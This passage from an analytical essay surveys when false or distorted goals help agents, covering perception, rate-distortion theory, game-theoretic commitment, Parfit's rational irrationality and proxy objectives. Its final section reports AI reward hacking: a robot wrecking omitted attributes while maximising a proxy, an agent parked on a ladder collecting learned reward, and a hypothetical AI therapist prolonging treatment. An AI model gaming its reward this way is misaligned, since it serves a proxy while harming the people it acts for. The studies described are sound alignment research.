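Payoff-tuned labels can also fail when the payoffs stay the same. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* discusses an objection about what animals do within their own lifetimes. An animal that sees only how good its situation is can tell that something is wrong but not in which direction to correct it. Suppose the animal from the earlier example can raise or lower the water by 1 after choosing a site, and that amounts of 0 and 5 also yield nothing. With labels for low and high, it raises the amount at a low site and lowers it at a high one, so it always ends up with 2 or 3 and gets 6. With labels for bad and good, it does equally well if it finds a good site. But a quarter of the time both sites are bad, and it has to guess whether to raise or lower the amount. It then averages only 3, which brings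 its overall average down to 5.25.

The preprint's framework partly accommodates this, since the payoff function can depend on the animal's condition and the kind of action it takes. Raising and lowering the water could have separate payoff functions. But the animal would then need one set of labels for several payoff functions, as in the simulations by Berke and colleagues.

### Which distinctions are worth keeping

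Dalla Riva also gives a general condition for when an animal should be able to tell two states apart. The animal has one set of labels for many tasks, and each task assigns a payoff f(w) to every state w. It has to estimate the payoff from the label alone. The distance between states w₁ and w₂ is the average over all tasks of

[f(w₁) − f(w₂)]².

If the distance is zero, the two states have the same payoff in almost every task, and the animal can merge them without harm. Merging any other pair adds to its average squared error. Dalla Riva calls labels "ecologically veridical" if they merge only states at distance zero. A new task can only add to the distinctions the animal needs, so an animal with more varied tasks needs finer perception, up to the number of labels it can have.

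This accommodates both sides of the dispute. With one task, the labels for bad and good water are ecologically veridical even though they ignore most facts about water, but enough varied tasks require a separate label for every state. Dalla Riva presents the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem as the case of a single task. That description fits the theorem less well than it fits the interface theory's claim about which labels evolve, because the theorem compares two strategies that use the same labels.

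An animal with too few labels has to accept some error, and the labels with the smallest squared error don't always lead to the best choices. Suppose that water amounts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have payoffs of 0, 6, 6 and 0 in 20% of choices, and payoffs equal to the amount in the other 80%. The average squared error is 1.0 if the animal labels amounts as bad (1 and 4) or good (2 and 3), and 2.0 if it labels them as low (1 and 2) or high (3 and 4). But when the animal chooses between two sites, its average payoff is 2.9 with bad and good and 3.0 with low and high. Squaring gives a lot of weight to the gap between 0 and 6, even though that gap matters in only a fifth of the choices.

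Dalla Riva's simulations show that a small error is also poor evidence of faithful perception. In some of them, agents perceived 11 states and could use up to 11 labels. In the family of tasks that distinguished the states most clearly, about 65% of agents eventually gave every state its own label. In several other families almost none did, but the average error was lower. The tasks in those families hardly distinguished some of the states, so giving those states the same label did very little harm, and mutations could undo a faithful labelling faster than selection restored it. Some of the false rewards that evolved in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations probably survived for a similar reason.

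*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) examines every case in a very small world. The world has four equally likely states (00, 01, 10 and 11), which can be grouped in 15 ways, and three tasks: naming the first digit, naming the second, and saying whether the two differ. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, and it describes itself as a worked illustration of established principles.

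Information, measured in bits, is how much an observation reduces uncertainty. Narrowing four equally likely states (00, 01, 10 and 11) to two gives one bit, and narrowing them to one gives two bits. An agent that groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11 always gets one bit and names the first digit correctly every time. Another agent groups 00 with 10 but recognises 01 and 11 individually. It gets 1.5 bits on average, but it must guess the first digit whenever the state is 00 or 10, so it is right only 75% of the time.

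The agent with less information wins because it keeps the distinction the task requires. Losing detail doesn't help by itself, since an agent can ignore distinctions it doesn't need. In 135 comparisons between a grouping and a finer version of it, the finer version allowed a higher score in 90 and the same score in 45.

That changes if using information reduces an agent's payoff. An agent that can't tell any of the states apart names the first digit correctly half the time. An agent that can recognise 11 but can't tell the other three states apart is right 75% of the time and uses about 0.81 bits. If a correct answer adds 1 to the payoff and each bit used subtracts more than about 0.31, the first agent has the higher average payoff, even though it gets more answers wrong.

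The third task illustrates another difficulty for labels tuned to payoff. Neither digit alone indicates whether the two differ, but together they do. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues cite Manolo Martínez (2019), a critic of the interface theory, on information that is useful only in combination with other signals. Suppose a berry is safe if it is red and soft or green and hard, and all four combinations are equally common. Half of the red berries are safe, and so are half of the green ones. Selection that tuned colour vision alone to payoff would therefore not favour distinguishing the colours, and an animal that judged berries by touch alone would be right half the time. An animal that perceived both properties would always be right. A label for the whole berry, "safe" or "unsafe", would work equally well, so the difficulty arises only if each sense has to group things separately.

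### Bits against losses

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with how much detail to give up. The rate is the number of bits an agent stores about each observation, and the distortion is the average harm from mistaking one state for another. If the agent will tolerate an average harm of up to D, the function R(D) gives the fewest bits per observation that any scheme can use to stay within that limit.

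In the water example, with payoffs of 0, 6, 6 and 0, one bit per site raises the average score from 3 to 4.5 if it separates the amounts worth 6 from those worth 0. A second bit adds nothing. When the payoff equals the amount of water, the first bit adds 0.5 and the second only 0.125. If each bit then reduced the score by 0.2, the animal would do best with one bit, for a net score of 2.8, compared with 2.725 for two bits and 2.5 for none.

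An error in V can matter here even if it preserves the order of outcomes and their relative distances. Suppose the animal thinks every payoff is twice its true size but correctly judges how much each bit subtracts from its score. It expects a net score of 5.85 with two bits and 5.8 with one, so it uses the second bit and ends up with a true net score 0.075 lower than if it had used one. The flat-hunter who overestimated flats had the same problem when she compared them with a known cost of moving.

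*The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2015) applies the theory to animals in increasingly complex environments. Mistaking a tiger for a bush is very harmful, mistaking a bush for a tiger is less harmful, and mistaking a tiger for a lion is nearly harmless. An animal with limited memory might therefore use one representation for both tigers and lions. Marzen and DeDeo ask how many bits the animal needs as the number of states, N, increases.

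The number of bits an animal needs depends on d_min, the harm done by the least harmful mistake. If the animal tolerates an average harm above d_min, that number levels off as the number of states grows, because the number of tolerable confusions grows too. Marzen and DeDeo compare this to a web search. As the web grows, more pages match the same few keywords, but the user doesn't need more keywords to find a satisfactory page. In one of their models, an animal that tolerates 1% of the harm it would suffer by guessing never needs more than 6.6 bits, or about 100 equally common labels, however many states there are.

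An animal that aims for an average harm below d_min needs at least

(1 − D/d_min) log₂ N

bits, which keeps growing. If D is half of d_min, the animal needs at least 5 bits for about a thousand states and 10 bits for about a million. Marzen and DeDeo therefore expect evolution to bring animals close to the threshold. More efficient brains allow finer distinctions, but beyond d_min each increase in complexity makes those distinctions more expensive. Animals should end up just able to make the subtlest distinctions that matter to them.

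This prediction assumes that the harm from mistakes and the burden of memory can simply be added together. It also takes the harms as given, and Marzen and DeDeo draw them at random in most of their models. In a real animal, the harms would depend on its goals. An animal that underrated the harm of being eaten might not distinguish tigers from bushes, so its memory would be efficient but would lack a distinction it needs to survive.

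### Grouping by goal

Evolution has to settle on one set of labels for many goals only if perception can't change. A learning agent might be able to regroup what it perceives whenever its goal changes. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, propose that an agent's goal should determine what counts as a state. Like Bowling and colleagues, they define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over possible experiences. A "telic" state is a set of distributions that the agent ranks equally. If the goal is to reach the exit of a maze, for example, two ways of walking belong to the same telic state if they are equally likely to get there.

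Exact ties are rare, so the agent also treats two distributions as equal if their chances of success differ by no more than a threshold ε. Rayo and Becker's gatherer had a similar limit, but on differences in expected happiness. With a larger ε, the agent tracks fewer, broader states.

Amir and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line. Its goal is to finish in a region on the right and avoid one on the left. With ε at 0.1, all its possible ways of moving fall into three telic states: those clearly more likely to end in the right-hand region, those clearly more likely to end in the left-hand one, and those about equally likely to end in either. The agent can ignore all other differences between ways of moving.

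The agent can also change its behaviour only a limited amount at a time. At first, it can get from its default way of moving to the telic state it wants in a single change. When the researchers move the right-hand region further away, that state is out of reach. The agent can't tell from its goal how to get closer, because it ranks no way of moving within reach above the default. The researchers' algorithm solves this by adding a new telic state, centred on the reachable way of moving that is closest to the target. The agent ranks this state above its default and below the target, so it can now reach the target in two changes.

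The algorithm has changed the agent's goal representation so that the new V makes a distinction the old one didn't. This agent benefits from a finer V, whereas the water-seeking animal could safely merge amounts. The added state helps in much the same way as the reward for height that helped Sorg's robot arm before it had ever reached the line. It suits one default way of moving and one limit on how much the agent can change its behaviour, and an agent that could change its behaviour freely wouldn't need it. The example shows that regrouping can put a goal back within reach, but we can't tell from a single navigation task how often agents would gain from regrouping, or how much effort it would take each time their goals changed.

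## Misperceived payoffs in games

A false goal helped most of the agents discussed so far by making up for some limit, such as short sight, a poor memory or coarse feelings. In a game with other players, an agent can gain from a false goal even if it optimises perfectly and knows everything relevant. The other players react to what the agent wants, so the outcome of each of its options depends on its V.

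### A firm that overvalues its output

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. Each firm's U is its profit. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1 earns (12 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, which is highest at q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. The same reasoning applies to firm 2. There is one Nash equilibrium, a pair of outputs that neither firm would want to change given the other's. In it, each firm produces 4 and earns 16.

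Now suppose firm 1 acts as if each unit earned it 3 more than the price, perhaps because its managers care about market share. It then prefers to produce (15 − q₂)/2. If firm 2 knows this, it expects more output from firm 1 and cuts its own. Firm 1 ends up producing 6 units and firm 2 produces 3.

| Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Outputs | Price | Firm 1 truly earns | Firm 2 truly earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
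| Faithful | Faithful | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Overvalues output by 3 | Faithful, knows | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Overvalues output by 3 | Faithful, doesn't know | 5.5 and 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 | 10 |
| Overvalues output by 3 | Overvalues output by 3, both know | 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Firm 1 gains only because firm 2 cuts back. If firm 2 doesn't know about the distortion and still produces 4 units, firm 1 produces too much and earns 13.75. If firm 2 does know and produces 3, firm 1 still produces too much. It produces 6 units but would earn more, 20.25, by producing 4.5. But firm 2 produces so little only because it knows that firm 1 won't stop at 4.5.

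The distortion also has to be the right size to help the firm. If firm 1 overvalues each unit by t and firm 2 knows this, firm 1 earns (12 − t)(12 + 2t)/9. Its profit rises from 16 with no distortion to a maximum of 18 at t = 3, then falls back to 16 at t = 6. It earns about 12.4 at t = 8, and less than 16 if it undervalues its output.

Firm 2 can have the same distortion. If firm 1 is distorted, firm 2 earns 9 if it stays faithful and 10 if it is distorted too. Each firm is therefore better off with the distortion whatever the other does, although both would earn more if neither had it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which having the distortion corresponds to defecting.

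### How common the advantage is

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that a player can gain from a distortion in almost every game of a broad class, not just in the duopoly. In these games, the players choose from a continuous range, such as how much to produce, their payoffs vary smoothly, each knows the other's preferences, and the equilibrium is not at the edge of the range. A distortion can have any degree in either direction, so a player might, for example, give the other's payoff a positive weight (altruism) or a negative one (spite). For almost every combination of game and type of distortion, some degree of that distortion raises a player's true payoff when the other player has none.

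The proof separates two effects of a small distortion. The direct effect, from the player's own change in behaviour, is close to zero because the player starts from the best reply, where payoffs are nearly flat. The indirect effect, from the other player's reaction, usually isn't close to zero. In the duopoly, a firm that overvalues its output by t loses t²/4 if its rival doesn't react. If the rival knows about the distortion and reacts to it, the firm gains 4t/3 − 2t²/9 overall. With t = 0.3, the firm loses about 0.02 in the first case and gains 0.38 in the second.

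Heifetz and colleagues then suppose that preferences that earn higher true payoffs become more common over time, through inheritance or imitation. The population can't end up with only faithful players, because when nearly everyone is faithful, a player with a slight distortion earns a higher true payoff.

Not every distortion helps. In a game where a little altruism helps, a little spite will usually harm. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the gain is. "Almost every" refers to the space of all smooth games, and the exceptions, such as games where one player's choice makes no difference to the other, may matter in practice. The proof doesn't cover games with only a few possible actions, because a slight distortion may not change what anyone does.

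Whether everyone loses when the distortion spreads depends on the game. Heifetz and colleagues analyse a version of the duopoly in which each unit one player produces lowers the other's price by b, where b is between −1 and 1. If a is the price when nobody produces anything, selection leads both players to overvalue each unit by

b²a / (4 + 2b − b²).

The firms above correspond to b = 1, just outside this range. The formula gives them an overvaluation of 2.4, and each earns 11.52 instead of 16. A negative b could describe business partners whose efforts make each other's work more valuable. With a = 12 and b = −0.5, each partner overvalues effort by about 1.1, and each partner's payoff rises from 64 to 66.6. An overconfident partner works harder, which makes extra effort worthwhile for the other too.

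The theorem also applies to delegates. An owner of firm 1 who wants only profit could hire a manager and pay them a small fraction of the sum of profit and 3 for each unit sold. The manager's V then differs from the owner's U, even though the owner isn't wrong about anything.

### Who can see the goal

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies how these results depend on whether players can observe each other's preferences. If nobody can, maximising true payoffs is evolutionarily stable. A distorted player bears the direct loss without changing how others play, like the firm that earned 13.75. If everyone can observe preferences, faithful players may not last. According to Heifetz and colleagues, Dekel's team found that in symmetric games with a finite number of actions, a population of faithful players can't stay at an equilibrium if they would all earn more by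 switching together to the same other strategy. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is such an equilibrium.

Real players usually know something about each other's preferences, but not everything. Heifetz and colleagues couldn't extend their theorem to this case, because games with private information tend to have a continuum of equilibria, and it isn't clear which one a small distortion would lead to. Their version of the duopoly has only one equilibrium, and the distortion survives in it even if each player sees the other's preferences with some error. They assume that the error is bounded, so that players can distinguish at least some distorted goals from faithful ones.

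Distortion helps firm 1 less when firm 2 is less likely to discover firm 1's goal. Suppose firm 2 discovers the goal 10% of the time and otherwise assumes firm 1 is faithful, and firm 1 knows whether firm 2 has discovered it. Overvaluing output by 3 then loses firm 1 about 1.8 on average. The best overvaluation is about 0.27, and it gains only 0.02. Overvaluing output by 3 benefits firm 1 only if firm 2 discovers the goal more than 53% of the time.

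A player would often do better by faking the distortion than by having it. If firm 1 valued output correctly but convinced firm 2 that it overvalued output by 3, it would earn the 20.25 that a truly distorted firm forgoes. If faking were easy, rivals would stop reacting to apparent distortions, and real ones would lose their advantage too. Heifetz and colleagues report that distortions still survive in their example if players can misrepresent their preferences but doing so reduces their payoff, with larger lies reducing it more.

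### Inherited views of a game

In *Evolving useful delusions* (Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz, 2014), simulated agents inherit a perception of a game's payoffs and act rationally on it. Agents can't see each other's perceptions, so if a false one helps an agent, it can't be because others see it and respond to it.

The true game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. In a friendly world, a defector who exploits a cooperator gets 1.3 and the cooperator gets −0.3. In a harsh world, these payoffs are 1.9 and −0.9. Cooperating therefore raises the other player's payoff by about 4.3 times what the cooperator loses in the friendly world, and by about 2.1 times in the harsh one.

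The 500 agents live on a random network in which each has three neighbours. Each agent inherits two believed payoffs, one for exploiting another agent and one for being exploited. It learns from experience how often neighbours cooperate, then takes the action with the higher expected payoff according to these beliefs, except that 10% of the time it does the opposite by mistake. In each cycle, a random tenth of the agents die, and their neighbours compete to replace them with offspring, with chances proportional to their true payoffs in that cycle. Offspring inherit their parent's believed payoffs, with occasional small mutations.

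After 2,000 cycles in the harsh world, most agents correctly perceived the game as a prisoner's dilemma. In the friendly world, none did. Most saw a game in which cooperating was the only rational choice, because they believed that exploiting a cooperator was worse than cooperating with one and that being exploited was better than mutual defection. They cooperated far more than the agents in the harsh world and had higher true payoffs.

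The false perceptions spread because offspring settle next to their parents on the network, so cooperators tend to have cooperative neighbours. An agent in the friendly world with three cooperating neighbours gets 3 per cycle. If it suddenly saw the true payoffs, it could defect and get 3.9. But its offspring would also defect, and once they had replaced its neighbours, it would get nothing from them. Kaznatcheev and colleagues note that cooperation wouldn't emerge in the prisoner's dilemma without such a structure. An existing theory of games on networks predicts that when each agent has three neighbours, cooperation should give way to defection if the benefit falls below three times the cost. The simulations roughly matched this prediction.

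Whether the false V is adaptive depends on how we define U. The false V is harmful if U is the agent's payoff this cycle, because an agent with an accurate V would score higher, but it can help if U is the number of descendants the agent eventually leaves.

The simulations also don't show that cooperation requires a false view of the payoffs. An inherited rule to cooperate would have produced the same behaviour. Selection acts only on what the agents do, so it can't distinguish between perceptions that all make cooperation look best. Kaznatcheev and colleagues suggest that their model may help explain religion, as a set of possibly false beliefs that promote cooperation, but they don't test this. They propose an experiment to test whether people misrepresent reality more in friendly settings than in competitive ones.

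They also tried a false belief about the world in place of a false goal. Some agents used what the psychologists Shafir and Tversky call quasi-magical thinking, behaving as if their own choice could influence someone else's when it can't. After each encounter, such an agent also counts what it would have done in its neighbour's place as evidence. Suppose it has cooperated four times and defected four times, and its neighbours cooperated half the time in each case. An ordinary learner estimates a 50% chance that a neighbour will cooperate, whatever it does itself. The quasi-magical agent estimates 70% if it cooperates and 30% if it defects. With the true payoffs of the friendly world, it expects 0.61 from cooperating and 0.39 from defecting, so it cooperates. The ordinary learner expects 0.35 and 0.65, so it defects.

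Cooperation was still common in friendly worlds when the agents saw the true payoffs and only this habit could evolve, but it was less common than when perceptions of the payoffs evolved. A false belief can therefore partly substitute for a false goal.

### Making oneself irrational

A person can sometimes see that she would be better off with different motives. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks what this implies for the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person's one supremely rational aim is for her life to go as well as possible for her. He calls someone "never self-denying" if she never does what she believes will be worse for her, and argues that many people would be worse off if they were never self-denying.

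In one of Derek Parfit's examples, a driver's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver nearby stops, and he promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will make him worse off, so he knows he won't pay. She can tell, and leaves him there. If getting home is worth 100 to him and the reward is 30, he gets 0, while a trustworthy man would have got 70.

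Transparency matters here, as it did for the firms. Suppose a trustworthy man is always believed and the never self-denying driver is believed with probability p. The driver would get 100p on average, and would do better than the trustworthy man if p were above 0.7. Parfit accepts that it may be best of all to seem trustworthy without being trustworthy.

A more extreme example is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about threats and commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe within five minutes. The police will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so they can't identify his car. If he refuses, the robber may kill a child to prove that he is serious. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane,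 and begs the robber to shoot the children and to go on torturing him. Threats no longer work on him, and he is less likely to note the car's licence number, so the robber has little reason to stay or to kill anyone.

In both cases, the man's motives affect what someone else does, but Parfit's example of Kate, a writer, involves nobody else. Kate believes that happiness is what matters for her, but her strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible, so she works until she collapses and is depressed for a while. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do that only if she cared much less about her books, and then writing would bore her. Suppose rewarding work adds 8 to her happiness each year and the collapses take away 2. Her total is 6, compared with perhaps 3 if she were bored. She would get 8 if she cared just as much and stopped in time, but no set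 of motives she could have would lead her to do that.

Kate has true beliefs about her U, since she knows that overwork is bad for her. But she overworks anyway, because her choices depend mostly on the quality of her books, and so her V is false. This reading assumes that U is her happiness. Parfit points out that if a person's good is the fulfilment of her strongest desires, Kate's overwork may be good for her.

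### Does this refute the theory?

Parfit denies that a theory must be wrong if people do worse by always acting as it says is rational. The Self-interest Theory gives a person the aim of having a good life, and being rational is not an additional aim. The theory also implies that she should acquire a new motive if she can and it would make her life go better. Someone who keeps a harmful disposition she could change is therefore failing to follow the theory. Parfit compares her to a patient whose doctor isn't to blame if she dies after ignoring advice to move to a healthier climate.

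Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, which he calls "rational irrationality". One objection is that Kate then can't avoid acting irrationally, and nobody ought to do the impossible. Parfit replies that she could have worked less if her desires had been different, and that the principle needs only this sense of "could". If it required that she could have acted differently with exactly the same desires, anyone who believed that desires determine actions would have to say that nobody ever acts irrationally.

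The philosopher David Gauthier objected that if a disposition is good for someone, acting on it is also rational, so the driver who has become trustworthy is rational to pay. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit replies with a case about two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, so the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first held that it would be rational to ignore even this threat.

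Gauthier later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit revises the case to meet this condition. In the new version, ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. Dying over a coconut still seems irrational. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be useful at the time of acting, but then he could no longer defend paying the reward, because being trustworthy helped the driver before the journey and is only a burden after it.

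Parfit also considers a version of the robbery in which the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man's mad behaviour is no longer useful, but he still beats his children because he loves them. On Gauthier's view, the beating is rational because it results from a useful state. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, and it is hard to disagree. He thinks such acts are side effects of a useful disposition, and that a person can accept a disposition without approving of everything it leads to.

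The two philosophers disagree about what to call the acts. Both think the driver should become trustworthy if he can, and both can accept that paying makes him worse off once he is home. The firm with the distorted goal is in the same position. Its goal earns it more than a faithful one would, but its output is too high given its rival's output.

### Does commitment need a false goal?

Firm 1 can get the same profit of 18 without any distortion. Suppose it signs a binding contract to produce exactly 6 units, and firm 2 can see the contract. Firm 2's best reply is to produce 3. Firm 1 wanted only profit when it signed, and it has no decision left to make afterwards.

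A fixed quantity can be a bad commitment if circumstances change. The table shows what firm 1 earns with each approach, including in a weak market where the price is 6 minus total output.

| Firm 1's approach | Normal market, firm 2 faithful | Weak market, firm 2 faithful | Normal market, firm 2 does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, no commitment | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Overvalues output by 3 | 18 | 4 | 10 |
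| Contract for 6 units | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Contract for 6 units, or 3 in a weak market | 18 | 4.5 | 0 |

The distorted firm does better than the one with the simple contract because it still responds to the market and to its rival. A more flexible contract could require firm 1 to produce whatever a firm that overvalued its output by 3 would produce, and firm 1 would then earn exactly what the distorted firm earns. Commitment in this game requires a policy that others can see and that the agent can't abandon, and a false goal is one way to have such a policy.

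Distorting a firm's goal may be relatively simple, since a single number determines how the firm responds to every market and every rival. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* considers what happens when agents can also use more elaborate strategies. Mutants that treat others as everyone else does but cooperate with one another can then invade any population that gets less than it could. For example, among firms that overvalue output by 2.4 and earn 11.52, two that recognised each other could produce 3 each and earn 18 each. This undermines the claim that preferences such as altruism or spite are stable. However, elaborate strategies are harder to learn and carry out, and if that burden is large enough, simpler preferences might survive.

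Parfit's driver could also have got home without changing his motives if he had left the stranger a watch worth more than the reward as a deposit. The father wouldn't have needed the drug if his safe had had a time lock that the robber could see. Without such a device, neither man can bind himself just by deciding to. The driver knows that he never does what is worse for him, so he can't sincerely decide to pay.

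The father takes the drug because he wants to save his children, so U guides the choice that gives him a false V. An agent that can change its own motives before anyone reacts to them therefore doesn't need to start with a false goal. A false goal is more useful to an agent that can't make such a choice, like an animal, or one that meets the other player too late, like the driver.

No contract would help Kate in the same way. She could bind herself to work a set number of hours at her desk, but she would enjoy them only if she cared about the books. Her happiness depends on what she wants as well as what she does, so she needs the motive itself. A binding rule could still help her with the overwork, if a friend locked her study at six every evening and she kept caring just as much about the books.

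## Proxy goals under strong optimisation

The firm that overvalued its output gained because its rival reacted. Even when nobody reacts, a false goal may serve an agent well while the agent is weak, but may do great harm once the agent is strong. Suppose a school judges its teachers by exam results. At first the pupils may learn more, because the teachers cover the syllabus more carefully. If the teachers put all their effort into raising results, they drill past papers and drop whatever the exam leaves out.

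Exam results are a proxy here, a measure that people optimise in place of the true goal. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The errors in a proxy are systematic, unlike the unbiased noise that made the flat-hunter too optimistic, so they don't average out.

### Attributes left out of the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. She is better off with more of any attribute. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also can't fall below a minimum.

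They prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state wasn't final.

Suppose a farmer cares about her harvest, h, and the quality of her soil, q. Her true goal is U = 4√h + q, so each extra unit of harvest adds less than the one before. The two share ten units of capacity, so h + q can't exceed 10. Soil quality can fall below zero if the land becomes contaminated. She tells a robot only to raise the harvest.

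| Harvest | Soil | True score, U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 10 | 0 | 12.65 |
| 16 | −6 | 10 |
| 25 | −15 | 5 |
| 100 | −90 | −50 |

A robot that can raise the harvest only to 4 does exactly what she would have wanted. One that can raise it to 9 leaves her where she started, and any stronger robot leaves her worse off. How much she loses depends on how low the soil can go. If its minimum is 0, she ends up with 12.65 and has lost very little.

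Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The robot will eventually push U below any score, however low, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Diminishing returns are a typical reason this condition is met. In the example, a unit of capacity spent on the harvest adds about 2 to U at the start, 1 when the harvest is 4, and 0.4 when it is 25, while a unit taken from the soil always subtracts 1.

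The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. If none can fall below zero, a system that optimises the sum of only two ends with about 7.1 on each and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would give a total of 20.

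The result depends largely on two of the assumptions. The first is that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. Real soil feeds the harvest, so a robot that planned several seasons ahead would look after it to some extent without being told to. A lossy V is less dangerous when what it leaves out is also a means to what it includes. The second assumption is that the robot always tries to increase what the proxy mentions. If the farmer had asked for a harvest of 6 and no more, she would have ended up with 13.8. Any target between 1 and 9 would have left her better off than at the start, provided the robot didn't waste soil in reaching it.

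The paper also considers two remedies. The robot could leave every omitted attribute as it is, so that gains on the proxy are gains on U. On the farm this would prevent all harm but also any improvement, since harvest and soil already use the full capacity. Or the farmer could keep revising the proxy. She would ask for more harvest at first, while capacity is worth more in the harvest than in the soil, and stop the robot at 4, where it is worth the same in both. This works if the robot changes the world slowly enough for her to respond, doesn't waste resources and doesn't stop her from intervening. With more than two attributes, the best possible state can be reached by combining the remedies. The robot trades off only the attributes where capacity is currently worth most and least, and the farmer keeps updating which ones those are.

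### Means mistaken for ends

A proxy can include everything that matters and still fail because it rewards a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how small this error can be. Its example has three states, which we can think of as a student waiting for a course to open, revising, and passing the exam. Waiting is worth 0 per step, revising −1, and passing 100 (a variable, M, in the paper). At each step of waiting, she has a 1% chance of getting onto a course. Once revising, she can carry on or take the exam, which she always passes. She then goes back to waiting.

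If she always moves on, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average, and she spends 100 of them waiting. She earns 100 − 1 = 99 per cycle, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose her V gives revision a reward of its own.

| Reward for revising in V | V per step if she moves on | V per step if she keeps revising | True score per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
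| 5 | 1.03 | 5 | −1 |

With a reward of 5 for revising, a twentieth of the reward for passing, she revises for ever and never takes the exam, which is the worst possible outcome in the example. The error does no harm until the reward for revising exceeds 0.99, so changing one number by about 2 on a scale of 100 is enough to make it harmful.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment this sensitive:

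- The agent can't return often to the states with high reward.
- It can return often to some state that is useful but has a true reward well below average.

We can check the first condition by making courses open half the time. A cycle then takes only four steps, and she gets stuck only if V assigns revision more than 33. Without the second condition she couldn't get stuck at all, because if revision always ended after one day, she would take the exam however much she liked revising.

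The paper measures the confusion by writing the proxy as a mixture,

V(s) = (1 − β)U(s) + βW(s),

where U(s) is the true reward in state s and W(s) is the value of being there, which includes the rewards that will follow. In the example with the 1% chance, she gets stuck if β is just over 2%. If courses open half the time, β has to be about 58%. The general theorem about the example is that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the agent gets stuck once the final reward is large enough and the chance of another try is small enough.

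Such mixtures arise easily when a machine learns what people want from their choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people choose between short stretches of behaviour by the rewards within them. If people also consider where each stretch leads, the method infers the wrong rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data on single steps, the learned reward equals the value W plus a constant, so β is 1.

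Video games provide some evidence of this. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key and can finish the level only once. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward. The paper with the three-state theorem also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with compulsions. The therapist earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and none after the patient is cured, so it keeps setting one-minute exercises. According to the paper, the theorem covers only the three-state example, and real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of this kind.

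Some of Sorg's agents did better when rewarded for means, but he had chosen those rewards by testing them on the true goal. The form of the reward matters too. If the student earned W as a difference of potentials, she would gain nothing by continuing to revise. Knox and colleagues (2024), whom the paper cites, studied a safer learned reward, which scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one. The exact reward preserves the best behaviour, but agents trained on approximations of it did poorly.

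### How much a safe proxy has to contain

The farmer could have avoided her trouble by mentioning the soil. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to specify in general to avoid such trouble. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and takes the action that scores best on a proxy fixed in advance. The proxy depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

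They compare two ways of being ignorant. A robot running an untrained program will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold c somewhere between these two. Let m be the average true score from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over environments and taken for the outcome where it is highest. To reach a score of c on average, the proxy has to contain at least

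(1/p) × [c log₂(c/m) + (1 − c) log₂((1 − c)/(1 − m))]

bits of information about the true goal.

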